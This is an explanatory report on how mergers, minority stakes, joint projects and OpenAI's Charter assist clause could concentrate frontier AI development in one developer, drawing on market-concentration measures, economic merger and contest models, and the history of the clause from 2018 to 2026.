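# Mergers, acquisitions and assist pledges as routes to a single dominant AI developer

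## How deals, as opposed to speed, could leave one AI developer in charge

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026 there are several, and each has rivals able to test its claims, match its products and hire away its staff. People who study AI governance worry about a single dominant developer, an organisation so far ahead, or so alone, that no other can check what it does with advanced AI. An organisation could reach that position by improving its models faster than its rivals improve theirs, or through combination, meaning any deal or pledge that puts two developers' people, models or computing power under one direction.

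Speed is the more familiar route to a single dominant developer. *AI centralization and the one ring* describes the usual version, in which one project is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and turns it into a "decisive strategic advantage" over the rest of the world. The essay is a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about such concentrated power, though it concedes that having many developers may make it harder to keep safety standards high. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs both sides and rejects the idea that centralisation is inevitable. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising development would be net bad because of the power it concentrates. How likely deals are to produce a single developer is a separate question from whether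 one would be worse than several, and it has had less attention.

### Why slow progress does not rule it out

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes a common objection to the idea that one AI project could outpace the rest. According to the objection, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. AI should therefore develop as the Industrial Revolution did, with steady growth across many projects that trade and steal ideas.

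Combining projects can put one developer ahead without any of them speeding up. Suppose ten projects each produce a tenth of all AI innovations every year, and none can outpace the other nine. If six of them come under one direction, the combined project produces 60% of the innovations, more than the other four together.

The arithmetic assumes that the six projects' outputs add together, which they may not. If all six were making the same discoveries in parallel, pooling their work would yield far less than six times what one produced. But putting their chips in one place might allow a training run too large for any of them alone. Deals would matter little if a leader pulled away in a few weeks, but slower progress gives companies time to negotiate a deal, get it past regulators and integrate two research staffs. It also gives the projects left outside time to form a bloc of their own, and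 ten projects could end up as two or three groups of similar strength.

### What a combination can pool

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists computing power, highly skilled labour and vast datasets as the key costs of a state-of-the-art model, which by 2025 could total hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers that combine can pool all of these, as well as their customers and their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), though some of these pool better than others.

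Computing power is the simplest case, since two companies' chips can serve one research plan once they are under common control. Computing power is also hard to get any other way. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train models. A developer that can't get any more new chips from suppliers can still add to its stock by acquiring a company that already has some.

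Researchers are a less dependable gain from a merger, because they can resign. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, but two trained models do not combine into one better model. The combined developer would probably keep the stronger model and use the weaker one as a source of techniques and training material, so much of the gain would come from having one fewer competitor. Combining datasets helps to the extent that they do not overlap. Revenue from customers pays for the next round of training, which is one way a lead can reinforce itself. The *International AI Safety Report* describes self-reinforcing dynamics that reward market leaders. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced $110 billion of new investment, lists compute, distribution and capital as the three things the company needed to meet demand. A merger with a large rival could supply some of each.

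### Forms of combination, ranked by how much control passes

1. **Assist pledge.** A developer promises to stop competing with another and help it if certain conditions arise. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known example, the assist clause, which covers a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. No control passes on the day of the promise.
2. **Minority stake.** An investor buys part of a developer, sometimes with votes or a board seat and sometimes without. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and have no vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.
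3. **Licence-and-hire deal.** A large firm hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Direction of the key people passes to the large firm, while the start-up keeps its name, its investors and whoever stays behind.
4. **Joint project.** Developers carry out their largest training runs together under shared management. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership that could in its last phase absorb the remaining private and national developers. Chip makers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or even exclusively. Companies that stayed out could still train smaller models or build on those of others. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".
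5. **Full merger.** One board directs everything both companies had, including the weights, the chips and the staff.

The order reflects what changes hands in a typical deal, and particular deals can differ. A developer that honoured an assist pledge might move its whole research staff onto a rival's project, which would have nearly the same effect as a merger. A shareholder with no votes may still have a good deal of influence if it also rents chips to the developer.

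### The frontier developers and their owners

The details of the two most unusual company structures come from the companies themselves, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI's percentages date from October 2025, before the February 2026 investment round diluted them. The voting figure for xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, comes from a newsletter post, Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

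| Developer | Who owns or backs it, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public since November 2026. Amazon has 14.6% and Google 13.4%, per Lichtenberg. The founders' company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust elects most of the directors, per Anthropic. |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation (26% in October 2025) appoints the board. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, per OpenAI. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank are the large backers of 2026. |
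| Google | Alphabet, its publicly traded parent company. |
| xAI | SpaceX, public since June 2026. Musk has 84% of the votes, per Parekh. |
| Meta | Publicly traded. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. |
| Alibaba and Moonshot (China) | Alibaba is publicly traded, and was an early investor in Moonshot. |

Some AI developers share backers, and few people would have to agree to a merger. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI and, as Lichtenberg notes, sells its own Nova models in competition with Anthropic's. Nobody can take over OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX by quietly buying shares on the market. At Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, a merger would ordinarily need the approval of a board on which the trust's appointees are the majority, and then a shareholder vote in which the founders have just over half the votes. An unwanted takeover is therefore very unlikely, but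 a handful of willing people could agree to a friendly one fairly quickly, subject to regulatory approval.

The size of a deal is a poor guide to whether it could leave one AI developer in charge. SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla are exploring what would be the biggest corporate merger of all time, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge*. The merger would give xAI a larger parent company but would not change the number of frontier developers.

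### Measuring concentration

Economists and regulators usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The index is near 0 when a market has very many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, whose index is 2,600. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when firms disappear and when the remaining ones become more unequal in size.

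Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of developers, which is the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration. For the Department's four firms it is about 3.8, slightly under four because the firms are not quite equal in size.

Now take five developers with 20% each. The HHI is 5 × 20² = 2,000, and the effective number is 5. If two of them merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, the HHI rises to 2,800 and the effective number falls to about 3.6. In general, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to the index, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. Further mergers give the following, assuming that the combined firm keeps all the customers of both:

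| Shares (%) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 2,800 | 3.6 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| 80, 20 | 6,800 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Two mergers among five equal developers leave three, but it matters a good deal who merges. If one developer buys two others, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. If it buys one and two of the others merge in response, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%.

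US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, an increase of more than 100 points in such a market counts against a merger. Five developers with equal market shares would already exceed that 1,800 threshold, and a merger between any two of them would add 800 points.

Measurements of the real market depend heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu uses usage shares from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, and gets an HHI of about 1,150 for July 2026, or an effective number of nearly nine. Counting the organisations that produce frontier models gives an HHI of about 490 for 2025, or some twenty effective developers. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, described the market for general-purpose AI as highly concentrated among a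 few players. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. OpenRouter is a single platform, and Akimitsu cautions that its figures are not a census. The count of organisations rests on a sample with 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, which must include many that were far from the best available at the time. Both numbers are therefore weak evidence about concentration among the handful of companies at the very top, where a combination would matter most.

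The same sample of models is far more concentrated when grouped by country. The HHI for 2026 is about 5,539 (a provisional figure, from 23 models), which gives an effective number of 1.8 countries. Nearly all the models come from the United States and China, so if each country merged its developers into one national project, the world would have about two developers left.

### Fewer developers and one dominant developer

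Most deals reduce the number of developers without leaving one in charge. A merger that takes the market from five developers to four makes it less competitive, but the three outside the deal can still publish rival models, expose false claims and offer customers and staff an alternative. Even when two are left, each has a reason to watch the other. Going from five equal developers to one takes four mergers, and regulators, boards and the remaining rivals can anticipate each one.

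If two developers are well ahead of everyone else, a single merger between them could create a dominant developer, however many weaker companies survive. Whether it would depends heavily on how close the third-placed developer is. The HHI doesn't show this, because it measures market shares rather than differences in capability. If five developers each had 20% of customers, the index would be the same even if one of them had an unreleased model two years ahead of the field.

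No combination has yet left one AI developer in charge, so most of the evidence covers only parts of the path. Economists have modelled when rivals gain by merging and when they do better to stay out and let others merge. The wording and history of OpenAI's assist clause bear on whether a developer would keep such a promise when doing so required a large sacrifice. A growing record covers AI mergers, both completed and refused, licence-and-hire deals, and the terms on which cloud and chip companies hold their stakes. Competition authorities and national-security reviewers have let some deals through and stopped others, and competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Studies of researchers who change employers or found new companies offer evidence on whether a combined developer could keep the people it acquired. Forecasters have also written scenarios in which governments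 or companies combine AI projects, which are the most speculative evidence but the only kind that covers the whole path.

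## What economic models say about merging into a monopoly

A monopolist usually earns more than competing firms would earn in total. In the simplest economic models, however, most mergers that stop short of monopoly reduce the merging firms' combined profits, and a firm that tries to buy all its rivals may face asking prices that add up to more than the monopoly is worth. These models assume that merging doesn't make firms better at their work, whereas AI developers that pooled their chips and researchers would be counting on an improvement.

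### The merger paradox

In *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) started from Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition, in which a few firms sell the same product, each decides how much to make, and the price falls as their total output rises. They found that a merger in this setting can lower the merging firms' joint profit, a result now known as the merger paradox.

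If two of three identical firms merge, the merged firm produces less than the two did separately, because it takes into account how each partner's sales lower the price the other receives. Before the merger, each partner ignored that effect on the other. The price rises, and the third firm responds by producing more. The merged firm ends up with half the market, down from the partners' combined two thirds, and the higher price doesn't make up for the lost sales.

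Dunaway (2017), in *Horizontal Merger Paradox*, a university lecture, works through the algebra for a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit. Each of *n* equal firms earns

$$\pi(n) = \frac{K}{(n+1)^2}$$

where *K* depends on demand and costs but not on the number of firms. With three firms, the two partners together earn 2*K*/16, or 0.125*K*, before they merge and *K*/9, or about 0.111*K*, afterwards. The outsider does nothing and goes from 0.063*K* to 0.111*K*. With five firms, four must merge just to break even (4*K*/36 before, *K*/9 after). Merging never pays for less than 80% of the firms in this model, and the threshold is a little higher in larger industries.

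The paradox depends partly on the demand curve. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a different curve under which any group of merging firms gains, even without cost savings.

For AI, the cost savings from merging probably matter more than the shape of demand. Dunaway adds a fixed cost that each firm must pay to operate. In the three-firm case, the partners lose *K*/72 by merging, about 22% of what one firm earned before fixed costs, so the merger is profitable if it saves them more than that in fixed costs. Two developers that each pay for a frontier training run, and would need only one between them, might well save that much. In most industries the savings are small. Dunaway puts them at around 1 to 2% for real mergers, which severely limits how often they can make a merger profitable.

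Dunaway also considers a merged firm that can commit to its output before its rivals choose theirs. With four or more firms, any two gain by merging, and the outsiders lose. In a four-firm market, the partners' joint profit rises from 0.080*K* to 0.083*K*, while each outsider's falls from 0.040*K* to 0.028*K*. The outsiders then have reason to merge too, and mergers continue until every firm has a partner.

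### The holdout problem

In the original model, outsiders profit from other firms' mergers, so each owner would rather the others sold first, and this makes firms expensive to buy. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, modelled firms that could bid for one another. The difficulty appears with just three firms in the quantity model. A monopoly would earn *K*/4. If only one of the two targets refused to sell, it would be one of two surviving firms and earn *K*/9, so neither target will accept less. Buying both costs 2*K*/9 and leaves the buyer with *K*/36, which is less than the *K*/16 it earned before the purchases.

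Kamien and Zang concluded that, under simplifying assumptions, firms can monopolise an industry by acquisition only if it starts with relatively few firms. Where buyers could still take over part of an industry, a rule against any owner acquiring more than half of the firms could prevent this. *Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984), an older paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, opens with a less reassuring view, quoting the claim that without legal restraints "anyone can monopolize an industry through mergers and acquisitions".

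Later models allow for more than one round of deals. In *Mergers under entry*, where one merger may lead to others, mergers that leave society worse off can arise even in industries with many firms. In *Do Mergers Lead to Monopoly in the Long Run?*, Gowrisankaran and Holmes modeled an industry with no antitrust policy and found that perfect competition and monopoly are both steady states, so an industry that reaches either one stays there. The holdout problem protects least against monopoly when there are few firms, and frontier AI has only a handful of developers.

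### A contest for one prize

The quantity model suits firms that sell the same product. In a race for AGI, developers spend heavily on chips and researchers before anyone knows who will succeed, and they can't get the money back if a rival succeeds first. Economists model such a race as a contest, in which each player's chance of winning a prize worth *V* equals its share of total spending. *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2002) lists competition in research and development among the situations that a contest describes better than the quantity model, because firms can't recover their spending whoever wins.

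Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, derives what equal players spend. Each of *n* players puts in (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² and wins with probability 1/*n*, so it can expect

$$\frac{V}{n} - \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2} = \frac{V}{n^2}$$

Five players between them spend 80% of what the prize is worth, and two players spend half. A merger therefore pays by reducing the amount that goes into fighting over the prize. Two of three players gain by merging, since they go from 2*V*/9 to *V*/4. Two of four lose, going from 2*V*/16 to *V*/9. Merging pays for smaller groups here than in the quantity model, though the groups still have to be large:

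| Equal rivals | Fewest that gain by merging, quantity model | Fewest that gain by merging, contest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 (four break even) | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |

The holdout problem also arises in the contest model. If one of five developers tries to buy the other four, each target can expect *V*/4 if it is the last one left outside, so buying all four would cost the whole prize. Kräkel and Sliwka let all the firms bid for one another and found no mergers with five or more firms. With four or fewer, monopoly is a possible outcome. If owners reward managers partly for sales, which makes competition fiercer, some mergers happen with as many as nine firms, but monopoly still requires four or fewer.

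A buyer could overcome holdouts with an all-or-nothing offer, under which a single refusal cancels every purchase. A target that refused would get only the *V*/25 it had before, so it should accept slightly more than that. The buyer would pay about 4*V*/25 for all four targets and keep most of the prize. But the targets have to believe that the buyer would give up after a refusal, and merging four of the five developers would still be profitable. A developer that refused could therefore expect the buyer to make a new offer to the other three, which would leave it as one of two survivors with *V*/4.

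One merger can also make another worthwhile. If two of four equal players merge and the other two stay separate, the merged pair loses. But the other two then gain by merging as well, after which each combined player expects *V*/4, twice what each pair expected at the start. A first merger that would be unprofitable on its own may therefore make sense to developers who expect their rivals to follow.

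All of these contest results treat the merged developer as having the same chance as any other player, as if the buyer had closed down everything it bought. For a race that depends on computing power this is the weakest assumption in the model. Corchón's formula for players with unequal costs allows a different calculation. Say that two of four developers merge, and that the merged developer can then get the same research progress for a fraction *k* of what its rivals pay. Its chance of winning is

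$$p = \frac{2-k}{2+k}$$

and its expected payoff is *p*²*V*. The merger pays as soon as *k* falls below about 0.955, a cost reduction of 4.5%. That is more than the 1 to 2% Dunaway gives for ordinary mergers, but it is a low bar for developers that could pool their chips into one larger training run.

If merging halves the cost, the merged developer has a 60% chance of winning and expects 0.36*V*, nearly three times the two partners' combined expected payoff before the merger. Outsiders gain from a merger that cuts costs by less than a third and lose from one that cuts them by more. When costs are halved, each outsider's expected payoff drops from 0.063*V* to 0.040*V*, which also makes it cheaper to buy. Holding out is then a poor strategy, and the outsiders would want to join the merger or form a bloc of their own.

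How far these numbers apply to AGI depends on how additional spending changes a developer's chance of winning, which nobody knows. *Merger and collusion in contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2001) showed that whether contestants gain from cooperating depends on how effort affects their chance of winning.

### Costs that favour a single firm

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. This tends to happen when starting up is very expensive but each additional customer costs little to serve, as with water pipes. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models would tend toward natural monopoly. (A foundation model is a large AI model that others can adapt to many uses.) Brookings' summary page of the same title gives the main reasons.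 Developing a model costs a great deal and running it costs very little, so the average cost falls as more people use it. One company can also make several models for different purposes more cheaply than several companies can make one each. The scarcity of talent, data and computing power keeps new companies out.

In a revised version of the work, *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) shifted their emphasis to the fierce competition among the leading developers, but they still found economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. In *Neural Network Effects*, their INET summary for a general audience, they urged policymakers to act quickly to prevent a winner-take-all outcome.

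RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of the same question in 2024. According to an outline of it, Coggle's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, the study listed the general conditions for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers produce foundation models, and applied them to the market as it stood. It looked only at pre-trained models, which matters because a company can have a large cost advantage in training a model without having one in the products people build on it.

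Several frontier developers were still competing in December 2026, so high training costs have not yet produced a monopoly. One likely reason is that the market has grown along with the costs. If a training run costs $10 billion and customers spend $100 billion a year, three developers can each afford a run, even though two of the runs are duplicates. If customers spent only $15 billion, that would cover only one run. Pressure to merge should therefore be strongest when revenue or investment falls short of the cost of the next generation of models, and the weaker developers would probably be the sellers.

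Free alternatives also limit how much a single developer could charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, whose weights anyone can download. But developers can stop releasing weights, and Meta kept those of its Muse Spark model private in 2026. The paper's own economic model is about customer lock-in. A company that builds an application on one developer's AI model learns how to adapt that model cheaply, and loses some of this advantage if it switches. A developer that wants such customers might find it easier to buy the rival that has them than to win them over. The lock-in weakens when customers can apply what they learned to another AI model.

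Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a concentrated market for another reason. They argue that a few established firms tightly control the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that a newcomer needs to compete. That would favour a few large companies, but it gives them no particular reason to merge into one.

### The safety case for fewer developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason why mergers could benefit everyone, not only the firms that profit from them. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

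A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. When it is 0, the teams don't mind who wins and have no reason to cut corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one settles on *s* = μ/(*en*), or on total safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ and *e* both set to 1, their formulas give these risks:

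| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, teams know their own or everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In their model, going from five teams to four lowers the risk by only a few points. Most of the improvement comes from the last merger, because the single team that remains has nobody to race and so takes every precaution.

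The rule that fewer teams are safer has one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams reduces the danger. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The exception has limited practical use because, with *e* at 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

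The effect on safety also depends on which teams merge. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A merger that lengthened the lead would let the leader take more care. If the second and third teams merged and nearly caught up, the leader would take less care, even though there would be one fewer team.

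Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned some of the assumptions. One commenter in *AI arms race* pointed out that an AI may have to be safe in at least some respects to be useful in the real world, in which case precautions would help a team win. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Both changes would weaken the link between the number of teams and the risk, and so weaken the case for merging.

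More seriously for the question of dominance, the model ignores the harm a single winner could do by using its AI as intended but for its own ends, so it leaves out Forethought's worry about concentrated power. Setting the risk for one team at zero also assumes that the merged developer knows how to make its AI safe and needs only the time. If that developer makes an honest mistake, there is no rival left to notice it.

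### What the models leave unmeasured

These models help identify which facts matter. Whether two of four developers would gain by merging depends on whether pooling cuts the cost of progress by more than about 4.5%, and whether the others would rather stay out depends on whether pooling cuts that cost by more than a third. The models can't supply the actual figure for two AI companies, which might save a great deal by sharing chips and then lose much of that saving if researchers left.

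The contest model also assumes that developers agree about their chances of winning, but real developers may not. If two rivals each believe they have a 60% chance of reaching AGI first, each will want more than half of the merged company, and no split will satisfy both. A merger is easier to agree on when one side can see that it is losing.

The owners in these models care about profit or, in the race model, about who wins and whether disaster follows. None of the models includes a founder who refuses to work for a rival, or a board with a duty to a charitable mission. Actual developers have refused mergers that might have been profitable.

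## What OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist says, and what became of it

OpenAI published its Charter, which contains the assist clause, in April 2018, according to a history by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). No other frontier developer appears to have published a similar pledge to stop competing with a rival and help it. OpenAI promised its help in advance and named no price, so the holdout problem from the economic models would not arise if OpenAI kept the promise.

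### The wording, phrase by phrase

OpenAI said it made this promise because it feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time for safety precautions. The model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* supports having the second-placed team help the leader when teams' capabilities are public and no third team is close behind.

The promise covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI gives no test for either quality and names no outside body to apply one, so OpenAI decides. "Value-aligned" presumably means committed to something like OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Any frontier developer could claim that commitment. "Safety-conscious" might refer to a developer's intentions, its spending on safety research or its results. "Project" could include a government programme as well as a company.

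The project must also come "close to building AGI before we do". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't say whether physical work counts, who would measure performance, or what "close" means. The words "before we do" limit the promise to times when OpenAI is behind, so the company would have to conclude that it was. It might not know, since a rival can keep its best models secret.

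OpenAI would then "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Stopping could mean ending its largest training runs or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale. Read literally, the promise applies only to competition with that one project, so OpenAI could go on competing with everybody else. Assistance could range from lending a few safety researchers to handing over chips and model weights. People often call the pledge "merge and assist", although it does not contain the word "merge".

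OpenAI left all of this to "case-by-case agreements", so the other project has a say too. The Charter includes no way to settle a disagreement over who would direct the work. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, called on the company to disclose any information about how it would carry out the commitment.

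The most specific part of the promise is OpenAI's statement that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The words "typical" and "might" make this an example rather than a rule, and there is no agreed method for estimating the chance. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI first or building it at all, which matters unless one project is well ahead of the others. Suppose that OpenAI and two other developers are level, and that there is a 90% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. Each has a 30% chance of being first, so none of them passes the test if success means being first. But if the losers usually catch up within a few months, each might have an 80% chance of building AGI at some point in those two years. If that counts as success, all three pass, including OpenAI.

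A board that didn't want to help could also cite other parts of the Charter. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and combining two leading developers might do that. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on how AGI turns out.

### The 2019 Microsoft investment

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked on safety at OpenAI when it wrote the Charter. His notes show he argued for the assist clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

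In 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. According to the *New Yorker*, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

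The account of the confrontation comes largely from Amodei, who now runs a competing company. The evidence for the provision is stronger. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. According to the memo, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so none could pass without it. GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case, but the memo is still OpenAI's own account from the time.

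Microsoft's veto covered the most complete form of assistance, a merger between OpenAI and the other developer. OpenAI could still have kept its promise without merging, by ending its own training runs and lending its researchers to another project. That would have been hard to do against Microsoft's wishes, because the deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

The Charter itself had some legal weight in those years. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors therefore had notice that OpenAI might put the pledge ahead of their returns. The largest of them also had a contractual right to stop a merger.

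Amodei, who fought hardest for the clause, left in 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic, and he now leads one of the companies most likely to benefit from it. OpenAI's board approached him about a merger in November 2023, but Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the aim was to persuade him to replace Altman.

### The 2025 memorandum with California

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the proposal did not mention the Charter. By default, the new company would not have inherited the pledge. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have opposed the change, obtained concessions before agreeing not to object. A lawyer in the Delaware office described the Charter as "one of the key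 concessions that we got".

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025) provides that the new company "will publish" the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain takes this to mean that OpenAI has recommitted itself to stop and assist. The group adds that the pledge isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has published the Charter, but OpenAI could meet that duty for years without ever acting on the stop-and-assist clause.

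The memorandum is unclear about whether OpenAI may edit the Charter. It refers to the Charter "as published" at OpenAI's web address, which might mean the text of October 2025 or whatever text is on the page at the time. If it means the 2025 text, OpenAI would need California's agreement to delete the clause, because neither side can end the memorandum alone.

Other parts of the memorandum could matter more if OpenAI ever considered helping a rival. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If a decision to stop competing counts as a safety issue, the directors couldn't reject it for hurting shareholders financially, which is the most obvious objection. A safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a model's release, which would achieve part of what "stop competing" means, but the memorandum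 doesn't give the committee power to send OpenAI's researchers or chips to another developer. The Foundation must approve any sale of the company's material assets and give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

### The April 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026, Altman set out five principles for OpenAI's work in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist pledge is not among them. Altman wrote that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker commitment than the assist pledge because it has no trigger and OpenAI would remain a separate developer.

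The Charter page still carried the pledge, word for word, in June 2026 and on 16 August. Altman's post was a new document that neither repealed the Charter nor mentioned it. Several commentators nevertheless believed OpenAI had dropped the pledge. In *Their principles*, caput wrote, "It is gone," and ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reported that OpenAI had removed the line entirely from the 2026 version.

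Under a different clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were for years set to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison noted that this clause appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman's post. That may have added to the confusion.

The omission is significant, even though the commentators were wrong about the deletion. Altman listed the principles that guide the company and left out its most demanding promise. He also committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the post doesn't explain what became of the promise he left out.

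OpenAI's later statements favour having several developers under common rules. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, puts building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals and calls for shared international standards. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This was a change of emphasis from April, when Altman promised people wide access to AI but did not present competing providers as the alternative to concentrated power, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November statement also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing a new threshold. Such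 limits, if every developer accepted them, would slow the race without reducing the number of developers, whereas the assist clause was meant to slow it by taking one developer out.

### Whether the condition has been met

In March 2026 critics argued publicly that OpenAI had already reached the point at which it had promised to stop competing. A month later, in a passage that thezvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz suggested an earlier date. Altman had written on his blog in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and they wrote that this was arguably the moment when the Charter would have OpenAI stop competing and start working with others.

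The two-year test is the easiest part to check against OpenAI's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as saying that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. In March 2026 the term had almost three years left, so the forecast did not by itself imply the Charter's example of a better-than-even chance within two years. By December 2026 about 25 months were left, and the forecast was very close to that example.

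OpenAI's leaders went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They spoke openly of the arrival of AGI, as did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Anyone who believes AGI is arriving can hardly think it has less than a 50% chance of coming within two years.

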